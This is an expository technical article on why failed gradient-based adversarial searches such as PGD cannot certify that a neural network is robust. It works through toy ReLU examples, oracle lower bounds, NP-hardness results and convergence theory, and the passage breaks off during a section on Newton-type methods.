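# Whether local optimisation can certify that a neural network has no adversarial inputs

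## The question and its terms

An adversarial input is an input, usually very close to an ordinary one, on which a neural network violates a property its designers want it to have. People look for such inputs mostly by local optimisation. They start from an ordinary input, compute how small changes to it would affect the network's output, and move step by step towards failure. Anybody can confirm a successful search by running the network on the input it found, but a failed search is harder to interpret. Developers would like to treat it as evidence that the network has no adversarial inputs, and a regulator deciding whether a network may steer a car would want to know how strong that evidence is.

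The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked the image classifier GoogLeNet by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (recounted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

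### The permitted region and the margin

Whether the altered panda is a fair test depends on which alterations one allows. The usual rule allows any image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the corresponding values in the original image x₀. Mathematicians call this set the ball of radius ε in the max norm, or ℓ∞ norm, although its shape is a box with one dimension per pixel value. Pixel values must also stay in their legal range, normally 0 to 1, and the part of the box within that range is the permitted region. This region is enormous even for tiny pictures. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the box around it has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with 237 digits. The rule is also somewhat arbitrary. A panda photograph rotated by two degrees looks much the same to a person but can fall far outside the box, where a proof about the box does not apply.

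A classifier computes a score for every class and answers with the class that scores highest. The margin at x is

h(x) = (score of the correct class at x) − (highest score of any wrong class at x).

It is positive where the network answers correctly. An adversarial input is a permitted x with h(x) ≤ 0, so a tie counts as a failure. The network is robust on the region if

h(x) > 0 for every permitted x,

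which amounts to asking whether the global minimum of h, its lowest value anywhere in the region, is positive. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of methods that prove robustness, pose the problem in the same way, minimising the gap between the correct class and one wrong class at a time.

The form also covers properties other than image labels. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show how to encode any combination of linear conditions on a network's outputs as a few extra layers, whose single output h is positive exactly when the property holds. If a steering network must never turn the wheel more than 10 degrees to the left, h is 10 minus the leftward angle, except that at exactly 10 degrees h is zero although the property holds.

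Proving robustness and refuting it require very different evidence. One point in the box with h(x) ≤ 0 refutes robustness, and checking it takes a single run of the network. A proof of robustness must cover every point in the box, including those that are never evaluated. The rules of the annual competition for programs that attempt such proofs reflect this difference. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), when two programs disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it.

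Because computers round numbers, even that check can count a point where h is almost exactly zero as a failure on one machine and not on another. The 2026 rules therefore require the input to obey its limits exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the program keeps its points, but its answer cannot overturn another program's claim of a proof.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

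Much of the work on proofs concerns networks built from the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the network computes a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. The permitted region divides into flat-sided cells, and the scores change at constant rates within each cell. The margin is also piecewise linear.

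Bunel and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. Its hidden units are a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), its output is y = −a − b, and the property to prove is y > −5. At least one hidden unit is zero for any input, so y = −|x₁ + x₂|, which has two linear pieces that meet along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, y never drops below −4 on either piece. The margin h = y + 5 is therefore at least 1 everywhere, and the property holds.

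That argument needed two cases. A network with n ReLUs can require as many as 2ⁿ. Many of these cases never occur, but the general problem is still NP-hard, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable on every network as networks grow.

### How a gradient search works

Training adjusts a network's weights, while an attack keeps them fixed and measures how the output responds to changes in the pixels. The gradient of h with respect to the input, ∇h(x), has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the margin changes as that value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes this one efficiently.

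Local optimisation was used against neural networks before the panda example. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that went online later, ran gradient descent against malware detectors, pulling the point back whenever it moved too far from the original file. Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer, and produced a set of visibly different pictures that the network all labelled "ostrich". They used L-BFGS, a relative of Newton's method that estimates curvature from successive gradients.

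Goodfellow and colleagues reduced this to one step, and their reasoning explains why changes too small to see can have such a large effect. If h were exactly linear, with weights w, the most damaging change within the limit would move every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The margin would fall by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is εmn for n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m. This grows with the size of the image, while the change to any one pixel stays at ε. Real networks are only roughly linear over the box, so for them the step only approximates the most damaging change.

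Repeating the step gives projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. In terms of the margin, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign ∇h(xₜ) ).

Here xₜ is the current image and α the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a nonzero slope moves by α in the direction that lowers the margin. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted region to the nearest allowed one. The search begins at x₀ or at a random point of the region, and stops when h reaches 0 or below, or when it has used up its steps. The attacker usually restarts it from several random points. Mądry and colleagues increase the training loss instead of decreasing the margin. With two classes the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ʰ),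 which rises exactly when h falls, so the two objectives are equivalent. With more classes, the loss and the margin can rank points differently.

PGD gets information about h only from the points it visits. It can stop at a local minimum, where no small permitted move lowers the margin, even though the margin is lower elsewhere. This happens in the toy network if the inputs are changed to run from −1 to 2 and the property is changed to y > −3.5, so that h = 3.5 − |x₁ + x₂|. A search that starts where x₁ + x₂ is negative moves to the corner (−1, −1) and stops there with a margin of 1.5. The property fails at the opposite corner, (2, 2), where the margin is −0.5.

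Starting points with a negative sum fill two ninths of the square, so one random start misses the failure about 22% of the time. Ten independent starts would all miss it about three times in ten million. This calculation uses a complete map of h. Nobody has such a map for a network of ordinary size, and the fraction of starting points that lead to an adversarial input is unknown, as is whether one exists.

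Most of the people who built these attacks acknowledged that local search can miss adversarial inputs. Biggio and colleagues warned that descent may end at a local minimum without evading the detector. Szegedy and colleagues called their own search an approximation because neural networks are not convex (for a convex, bowl-shaped function, every local minimum is a global minimum). Mądry and colleagues were more hopeful about PGD and conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would do no better, but they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

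### What counts as a proof

A certificate is a checkable proof that h is positive on the whole permitted region, such as the two-case argument for the original toy network. A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates. It is sound if it never certifies falsely, so that one can always trust its "yes", as *Fast and Complete* (2020) puts it. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides the question. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use the words in almost the same way, but add that any counterexample a sound verifier returns must be genuine. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, instead call an algorithm complete if it never falsely reports a violation.

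A verifier can be sound without being complete. Interval arithmetic, one of the simplest methods, tracks only the range of each quantity through the network. In the original toy case, x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and y cannot be below −8. This bound is valid but gives only h ≥ −3, so the verifier must answer "unknown". The ranges don't capture the fact that a and b are never both positive. Splitting the square along x₁ + x₂ = 0 and bounding each half separately accounts for this and gives h ≥ 1. Exact verifiers keep splitting until they reach an answer, but the computation required can grow exponentially.

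"Nothing found" does not fit this scheme. A program that treats it as "the property holds" is an unsound verifier, as the altered toy network shows. Treating it as "unknown" is safe, but then the program never certifies anything. The record of the search contains no proof that could be extracted later, since it covers only the points visited. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, exclude attacks from the techniques that can certify a network for much the same reason. At the 2026 competition, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a program that declared "holds" after every failed attack would need to be right more than 15 times in 16 to gain points from those answers, assuming its errors were detected.

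A failed search gives only an upper bound on the global minimum of h. If the lowest margin it reached is 1.5, the minimum is at most 1.5. A certificate needs a lower bound, which no number of failed searches can provide. The size of the remaining margin also doesn't show whether the property holds. Every PGD search on the original toy network, where the property holds, ends with a margin of 1, while the failed search on the altered network, where the property does not hold, ends with a larger margin of 1.5.

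Li and colleagues point out that an attack that found an adversarial input whenever one existed would be a complete verifier. A failed search by a particular attack therefore certifies that a network is robust only if one can show that the attack never misses an adversarial input.

### Found, likely, existing

Reports of failed attacks often run together three claims: that the search found no adversarial input, that none is likely, and that none exists.

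"The search found none" reports the result of one search, with its particular step size and number of restarts, and it stays true even if a better attack later succeeds. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) lists this claim separately from robustness proper and comments that nobody knows whether a later attack will find an adversarial input. "None exists" is the formal statement that h(x) > 0 for every permitted x. It implies that every attack will fail, but the converse does not hold.

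"None is likely" can refer to quite different probabilities. In the literature on probabilistic robustness, it concerns the share of the region that is adversarial. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, draw inputs at random from a chosen distribution and estimate the probability that the property fails, written here as P(h(X) ≤ 0). *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) frames the question as what proportion of the ball is adversarial. This may be the right question for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but a small proportion gives little assurance against an attacker who follows gradients. In the altered toy network, the adversarial corner takes up one seventy-second of the square. Fifty random draws would miss it about half the time, while a single gradient search finds it from seven starting points in nine.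 Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits.

A developer who says that an adversarial input is unlikely after a month of failed attacks usually means that the region probably contains none. How confident the developer should be depends on how likely an adversarial input was to exist before the attacks were run, and on how often those attacks would have found one if it existed. This probability is different from the share of the region that adversarial inputs occupy, since a network can be certain to have them even if they occupy only a billionth of the region.

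Probabilistic verifiers use random numbers and may certify falsely, but only with a probability below a limit fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Li and colleagues require that limit to hold for any input, however the network behaves around it. PGD with random restarts also uses random numbers, but it has no such limit, because its chance of missing an adversarial input depends on the shape of h.

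## What a gradient search can prove by itself

Optimisation theory has guarantees for gradient methods, but they describe the point where a search ends up, which is a separate matter from whether an adversarial input exists. The standard guarantee applies to a smooth function whose gradient changes at a limited rate, so that for some constant M the gradients at two points a distance r apart differ by at most Mr. If each step is 1/M times the gradient, it lowers h by at least ‖∇h(x)‖²/2M, where ‖∇h(x)‖ is the gradient's length. The drops over T steps cannot add up to more than h(x₀) − h*, where h* is the global minimum. At least one of the points visited must therefore satisfy

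‖∇h(x)‖² ≤ 2M · (h(x₀) − h*) / T.

With enough steps, the search reaches a point where the gradient is arbitrarily small. If the search is restricted to a permitted region, the corresponding result is a stationary point, where no permitted direction lowers h to first order. This point might be a local minimum, a saddle, or a maximum if the search started there.

The convergence argument uses h* only as a lower bound on the values the search can reach, and it gives no way to compute h*. Each point the search visits gives an upper bound on h*, but convergence does not add a lower bound that we can compute. Convex functions are the exception, because the value and gradient at one point bound the function from below everywhere.

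A gradient search can prove less about ReLU networks than about smooth ones, because their gradients jump wherever a ReLU switches on or off. *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions* (Tian and So, 2025) reviews the theory for functions made of linear pieces. Under mild conditions, the points a search settles towards are stationary in a weak sense, but nobody can say in advance how many steps it will take to get near one. For any step size, starting point and number of steps T, there is a function of two variables on which none of the first T points is near a stationary point, and every gradient within a distance of 0.25 of those points is longer than 0.12. Tian and So also cite Kornowski and Shamir's result that, in the worst case, any local method needs exponentially many evaluations to get near a stationary point.

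The gradient is also not a reliable sign that a minimum is close. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 no matter how close x is to zero, so a gradient search keeps stepping back and forth across zero.

### A spike that the search never visits

A network with one input and four ReLUs is enough to show how much a converged search can miss. Let the permitted region be the interval from −1 to 1, and let

t(x) = ReLU(x − 0.80) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.85) + ReLU(x − 0.90),

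h(x) = 1 + 0.2x − 30 t(x).

The function t is a small tent that is zero up to 0.80, rises to 0.05 at 0.85, and is back at zero from 0.90 onwards. (The fourth ReLU supplies the 0.2x term in h, since 1 + 0.2x equals 0.8 + 0.2 ReLU(x + 1) on this interval.) At the tip, h(0.85) = 1 + 0.17 − 1.5 = −0.33, so 0.85 is an adversarial input.

A search that starts at x = 0, where the slope is 0.2, moves left. The slope stays the same all the way to the edge, x = −1, where the search stops with a margin of 0.8. It has converged properly, since −1 is a true local minimum. The outcomes for all starting points, with steps too small to jump over the tent, are as follows.

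| Starting point | Slope of h there | Search ends at | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.80 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | −29.8 | 0.85 | −0.33 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 30.2 | 0.85 | −0.33 |
| 0.90 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.85 | −0.33 |

Searches that start to the right of the tent also succeed, because the gentle slope leads them into it. In all, gradient search reaches the violation from a tenth of the interval and fails from the other 90%. The adversarial inputs run only from about 0.839 to 0.861, or 1.1% of the interval, so gradient search is about nine times as likely to find one as a random draw.

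Without the tent, the margin is 1 + 0.2x. A search from 0 visits the same points as before and gets the same value and slope at each, since t is zero everywhere to the left of 0.80. It ends at −1 with a margin of 0.8, which is now the global minimum. This network is robust and the one with the tent is not, but the two searches produce identical records, so any rule that gives a verdict based only on this record will be wrong about one of them. More steps from the same start would not help. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) calls the inference from a failed attack to robustness invalid.

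With more inputs, the tent becomes much harder to find. Let the margin be h = 1 − 30 · min(t(x₁), …, t(x_d)), where each of the d inputs lies between −1 and 1. A modest ReLU network can compute this, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The margin is −0.5 where every input equals 0.85. Outside a cube of side 0.1 around that point, the margin is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. A gradient search therefore succeeds only if it starts inside the cube, which fills 1/20ᵈ of the region. With ten inputs, that is about one start in ten trillion.

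### How many evaluations would be enough

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin built a general theory from arguments of this kind in their 1983 book *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization*. They treat the function as an oracle. A method picks a point, receives the value and derivatives of h there, and uses this information to choose its next point. They count how many queries a method needs before it can guarantee a correct answer.

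Evaluating the margin h and its derivatives at finitely many points cannot prove that a neural network is robust unless something limits how abruptly h can change. Suppose a method evaluates N points, finds a margin of 1 and derivatives of zero at each, and declares the network robust. Some small ball in the region contains none of those points. Another function could equal h outside that ball but fall below zero at its centre. The method would get the same results for that function and declare robustness incorrectly. Higher-order derivatives do not help, because the two functions agree in a neighbourhood of every point evaluated. The argument therefore applies to Newton-type methods as well as PGD.

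A global limit on the slope changes the position. Suppose it is known that h changes by at most L times the largest change in any one input; L is then a Lipschitz constant. It follows that

h(y) ≥ h(x) − L · maxᵢ |yᵢ − xᵢ|,

so one positive value h(x) rules out adversarial inputs everywhere closer to x than h(x)/L. Here at last is a bound from below. In the spike example the slope never exceeds 30.2. Somebody who knew that limit could prove the tentless margin positive with about thirty well-spaced evaluations.

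Thirty is a small number because there is only one input. Suppose the region is a cube of side 2 in d dimensions, L = 10, and the margin is never above 1. Each evaluation then clears a cube of side at most 0.2. The region has (2/0.2)ᵈ = 10ᵈ times the volume of that cube, so a proof needs at least 10ᵈ evaluations. That is 100 for two inputs, ten billion for ten inputs, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Even if each evaluation cleared a cube half as wide as the region, the MNIST proof would need at least 2⁷⁸⁴ evaluations.

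A better method would not reduce these counts. If any evaluation is left out, some point y is more than 0.1 away from all the points tried, and a function with the same slope limit can equal 1 at all of those points and still be negative at y. An early theorem in Yurii Nesterov's textbook *Introductory Lectures on Convex Optimization* (2004) likewise shows that any method needs 10²⁰ evaluations in the worst case to find the minimum value of a function of ten variables to within 0.01, on a cube of side 1 with L = 2.

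The same argument applies to random starting points. Suppose we divide the region into 10ᵈ small cubes and run the randomised method on a function without a spike. If the method makes N queries, it enters at least one of the cubes with probability at most N/10ᵈ. If we then add a spike inside that cube, the method behaves as before unless it enters the cube, so it almost always misses the violation when N is much smaller than 10ᵈ.

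### What the weights could reveal

An attacker who has the network's weights has more than an oracle, because the weights describe h completely. In the one-input example, the margin is piecewise linear and can bend only where a ReLU's input passes through zero, so within the interval it bends only at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. A piecewise linear function on an interval reaches its minimum at a bend or an endpoint, so evaluating the margin at −1, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 1 is enough to decide whether the property holds.

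PGD, by contrast, uses the weights only to compute the gradient at the current point, by backpropagation. The search would run identically if someone else held the weights and returned values and gradients on request, so the oracle argument applies to it in full.

Methods that read the weights have enough information, so the obstacle for them is the amount of computation, which complexity theory measures by how the running time grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Does this network have an adversarial input?" is in NP, with the input as the evidence. An NP-complete question is in NP and at least as hard as every other question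 in NP. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that no polynomial-time method answers any NP-complete question.

Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They started from 3-SAT, the problem of making a logical formula true when the formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, "not A" becomes 1 − A, and a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

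1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

For inputs of 0 or 1, this equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the values of all the clauses, so its output reaches the number of clauses exactly when the inputs encode an assignment that makes the whole formula true. If the property to verify is that the output stays below that number, an adversarial input is a solution to the formula.

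The difficulty lies in the inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause has the value 1, and the network reports a solution whether or not the formula has one. To try to keep each input x near 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. But it lies in that range for every x from 0 to 1, and at ½ it is zero. Requiring it to equal ε would work, since for a small ε only 0 and 1 satisfy that. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found faults in this part of the proof and in the part that places the problem in NP, and repaired both. They saw no reason to doubt the result itself.

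Their repair also shows that the difficulty comes from not knowing which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these states are guessed, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The whole problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs there are. It remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and even when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

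A gradient search that always finished in polynomial time and found an adversarial input whenever one existed would solve 3-SAT, so P would equal NP. If the search used random restarts and had only a small chance of missing one on any network, then NP would lie within BPP, the class of questions that randomised algorithms answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers think that is just as unlikely. If every robust network had a certificate of polynomial length, however hard to find, then NP would equal co-NP, the class in which every "no" has short evidence. Few people expect that either, so some robust networks probably have no short proof of any kind.

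Gokavarapu and colleagues make a stronger claim in their introduction, stating unconditionally that on some families of networks any complete verifier needs time exponential in the number of ReLUs. Since the problem is in NP, proving this would also prove that P and NP differ, so the claim holds only under an assumption.

### Approximate answers and noisy weights

Even approximating the smallest change to an input that makes a network fail is hard, at least when the change is measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to each input value. Call this smallest total r₀. A verifier that can't find r₀ might still guarantee that no change smaller than some r succeeds, and r₀/r measures how far that guarantee falls short. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can keep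 this ratio within about ln n for every network with n neurons. With 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The proof doesn't cover the box-shaped regions that most attacks use, so it doesn't settle how hard approximation is there.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a technical report from July, argues that verifying a network can remain hard after a little random noise is added to its weights. The difficulty would then not depend on exactly balanced weights. This differs from the simplex method for linear programs, which can take exponential time on specially built problems but runs quickly once those problems are randomly perturbed.

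Soltanalian uses four ReLUs per clause. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the values of the literals, the clause contributes

⅔ [ReLU(ℓ₁ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₂ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₃ − ½)] − ReLU((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − ⅓).

When the inputs are 0 or 1, a true clause contributes ⅓ and a false clause contributes 0. Setting every input to ½ no longer inflates the output, since each clause then contributes −⅙. Rounding every input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never lowers the output, so the network's maximum over the cube is a third of the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy.

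This construction is also close to the worst case for local search. Suppose the property is that the output stays below a fixed threshold, so the margin falls as the output rises. A point near a corner of the cube rounds to that corner, where the margin is at least as low. With n variables, each of the 2ⁿ corners is therefore a local minimum of the margin. Reaching one shows how low the margin gets in the surrounding cube of side ½, but not at the other corners.

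Soltanalian shows that noise does not help by starting from a theorem by Håstad: it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the m clauses. With a threshold of 19m/60, the lowest margin is −m/60 in the first case and at least m/60 in the second. Both the gap between these margins and the total effect of the noise grow in proportion to m. If the noise added to each weight and bias has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, against weights of up to 1, it leaves the answer unchanged with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−m/8), which exceeds 99.96% for the formulas in the proof. A verifier that was always correct and took polynomial time on average after the noise, whatever the original network, would therefore imply that NP is contained in BPP.

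The report's single author acknowledges relying substantially on language models to explore the proof and draft the text. Its computations on 18 random formulas match the expression for the maximum to about 14 decimal places, which supports the construction but cannot test the theorem about running time.

### One network is not a worst case

These results all concern unlimited families of networks. For one trained network and one permitted region, the answer is a fixed yes or no, and a verifier may well find it quickly. Katz and colleagues demonstrated this in the same paper that argued for NP-completeness. They tested a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Their program only had to split a small fraction of the ReLUs into separate on and off cases. Around one input, it proved in 57 seconds that no change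 of up to 0.01 per coordinate alters the network's advice, and it found an adversarial input within 0.05 in 24 seconds. Around another, it took about four hours to prove robustness up to 0.1.

Part of the reason is that a ReLU adds a case only if it is on for some inputs in the permitted region and off for others. If only 20 of the 300 ReLUs can switch in a small box, there are at most 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. Weng and colleagues also found approximation manageable on small networks, where their guaranteed radius was within a factor of two or three of the exact one and their programs ran more than 10,000 times faster than an exact verifier. Soltanalian says his theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on trained networks. He lists conditions under which fast methods remain possible, including a fixed number of inputs and few ReLUs that can switch.

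Hardness also does not make it likely that a trained network has adversarial inputs beyond PGD's reach. Training might produce nothing like Soltanalian's cube of local minima, or it might produce something like it in places. A person can also build such a network on purpose, and can even hide the bad input with cryptography. The theorems do imply that nobody can prove that a fast local search catches every violation in every ReLU network, unless P equals NP or NP lies within BPP. A claim that such a search catches every violation in a particular network therefore has to rest on some property of that network.

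Katz and colleagues point to the same difference when they compare their verifier with a method that checks a finite grid of inputs. The grid method has to assume that the grid points represent the inputs between them, whereas their verifier rules out irregularities there. A grid that has no point inside the tent at 0.85 would miss it.

### Recognising a local minimum

For some functions, it is hard to prove even that a failed search has reached a local minimum. *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming* (Murty and Kabadi, 1987) considers the function xᵀQx, a sum of multiples of products xᵢxⱼ, on the region where no coordinate is negative. The gradient is zero at the origin, so the first-order conditions for a local minimum hold there. The origin is a local minimum unless some choice of non-negative coordinates makes the function negative, and deciding whether such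 a choice exists is NP-hard.

*On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) explains the reduction and gives an example with two coordinates, 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂². The function is constant at zero along the first axis and falls along the second, so the origin is not a local minimum. The point (1, 0) is a local minimum, since the function equals 2x₂(x₁ − x₂), which is not negative nearby. One can inspect all the directions when there are two coordinates, but the number of combinations to rule out can grow exponentially as the number of coordinates rises into the hundreds.

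A companion paper, *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020), examines which of these checks are hard for polynomials. A computer can quickly check whether the gradient at a point is zero and whether the curvature there is not negative in any direction. Checking whether the point is a local minimum is also quick for polynomials of degree three or less, but it is NP-hard from degree four onwards.

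Finding a local minimum can be hard even if a search may stop at whichever one is easiest to recognise. Pardalos and Vavasis asked in 1992 whether a polynomial-time method could always find a local minimum of a quadratic function on a bounded region with flat sides. Ahmadi and Zhang showed that, unless P equals NP, no such method exists, and none can even guarantee a point within a distance of cⁿ of a local minimum, for any constant c, where n is the number of variables. The result does not carry over directly to PGD, because a quadratic function is not a network and their regions are corners cut off by a sloping face, not the boxes used in image attacks.

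Checking is harder still for functions with kinks. On a smooth function, a first-order test of a point consists of computing the gradient and looking at its length. On a piecewise linear function, exponentially many pieces can meet at one point, and *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) proves that deciding whether a point passes one form of the test is co-NP-hard, even if an approximate answer is acceptable. At a kink, a point passes the exact version of this test if and only if it is a local minimum. Tian and So (2025) show that a weaker test, which points other than local minima can also pass, is NP-hard.

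Their results for networks concern the training loss as the weights vary, whereas an attack varies the input. Their general result also applies to attacks, because the functions in their 2023 proof are maxima and minima of linear functions, and a ReLU network of similar size can compute any of them as its margin. So for some networks, nobody can efficiently decide whether the point where PGD stopped is a local minimum.

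Ordinary software can compute the wrong gradient at a kink in much simpler cases. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, whose slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a common package for training networks, assigns a ReLU the slope 0 at its kink, so it returns a gradient of 0 at x = 0. The point therefore looks stationary, and a search that began exactly there would not move.

Tian and So point out that searches rarely land exactly on a kink, because of rounding and random starts. At nearly every point a search visits, the gradient exists and backpropagation computes it correctly. But gradients stay large near a kinked minimum, as with |x|, so their size can't be used to tell that a minimum is close. For networks with one hidden layer, Tian and So offer a test that looks for a nearby kink and checks that point instead. They prove the test reliable if the search is close enough and certain conditions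 hold. Even then, the test establishes only that a point is stationary. In the spike example, −1 is stationary, but there is still an adversarial input at 0.85.

### Where gradient steps provably succeed

Gradient attacks also provably succeed in some settings, which helps explain why they work so often. Amit Daniely and Hadas Schacham proved the first such result in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ₂ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They studied ReLU networks with random weights, in which each layer is narrower than the one before. They showed that, for most such networks and most inputs x, gradient descent with small steps changes the sign of the output after moving a distance proportional to ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of its coordinates.

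The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of k units. Suppose the input has length √d, each hidden unit has d independent random weights with variance 1/d, and each unit's output weight is +1/√k or −1/√k at random. About half the units are on, and their contributions partly cancel, so the output has a typical size of 0.7. The gradient is a similar random sum, also about 0.7 in length. If the network were linear nearby, a step of length 1 along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output towards zero, would typically be enough to reach zero. The length of this step does not depend on d, while the input's length grows as √d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is 388, so the step is about 0.26% of the input's length.

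It remains to show that the network is close to linear over such a step. When d and k are large, the step changes each hidden unit's input very little, so few units switch on or off. Sébastien Bubeck, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues turned this into a proof in *A Single Gradient Step Finds Adversarial Examples on Random Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2021). They showed that one step suffices even when the hidden layer is much wider than the input, provided that its width grows more slowly than exponentially in d.

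Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to several layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). Their extension requires independent normally distributed weights, a fixed number of layers, and widths that do not differ too much from one layer to the next. Some limit on depth is necessary because, as they showed, sufficiently deep random networks have a constant probability of computing a function that barely changes, so a small step may not change its sign.

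Even with these theorems, a failed attack does not certify that a trained network has no adversarial inputs. The theorems give probabilities over randomly drawn weights, but training chooses weights to fit data. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against it, is designed to find weights for which gradient steps fail to find adversarial inputs.

If the gradient step fails on a network that does have random weights, then the network or the input is a rare exception to the theorem, which guarantees success only with high probability. The theorem does not describe these exceptions. Some may be robust, and others may have an adversarial input in a direction that the gradient does not indicate. The proofs show that adversarial inputs are common in these networks and that gradient steps reach them, but none of the three papers proves that the search never misses one, even for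 random networks.

The proofs show that it would matter how closely the margin follows its linear approximation over the whole permitted region. In the spike example, the approximation at 0 predicts a margin of 1.17 at 0.85, but the true margin is −0.33. This difference can't be determined from the gradient at 0, and a bound on it would have to come from the weights.

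## Newton-type methods with and without a globalisation strategy

PGD treats the margin's slope as constant over each step. Newton's method also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, which makes it much faster than gradient descent near a minimum. Several groups have based attacks on it to look for adversarial inputs that PGD misses. In its basic form, however, Newton's method can miss a violation that gradient descent finds in one step. Globalisation strategies correct this, but they guarantee only that the search reaches a stationary point.

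### The Newton step

Near a point x, a quadratic model approximates the margin after a move s:

m(s) = h(x) + gᵀs + ½ sᵀHs.

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. If the model curves upwards in every direction, it has a single lowest point, where its own gradient g + Hs is zero. Solving for s gives the Newton step,

s = −H⁻¹g,

which in one dimension is −h′(x)/h″(x). Newton's method takes this step, builds a new model at the new point and repeats.

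The classical theorem about its speed concerns a stationary point x* where H is invertible. Let μ be the smallest absolute value among the eigenvalues of H at x*, which measure curvature along its principal directions. Suppose also that the Hessians at two points a distance r apart differ by at most Kr. If the method starts within μ/2K of x*, then

‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖ ≤ (K/μ) · ‖xₜ − x*‖²,

so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

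As an example, let the permitted region be the interval from −2 to 2 and the margin be

h(x) = x⁴/4 − x² + 2x + 4.

The slope is x³ − 2x + 2 and the curvature is 3x² − 2. The only stationary point is x = −1.769, where the margin reaches its global minimum of about −0.22. Starting from −2, Newton's method reduces the error from 0.23 to 0.031, then 0.00066, then 0.0000003 in three steps.

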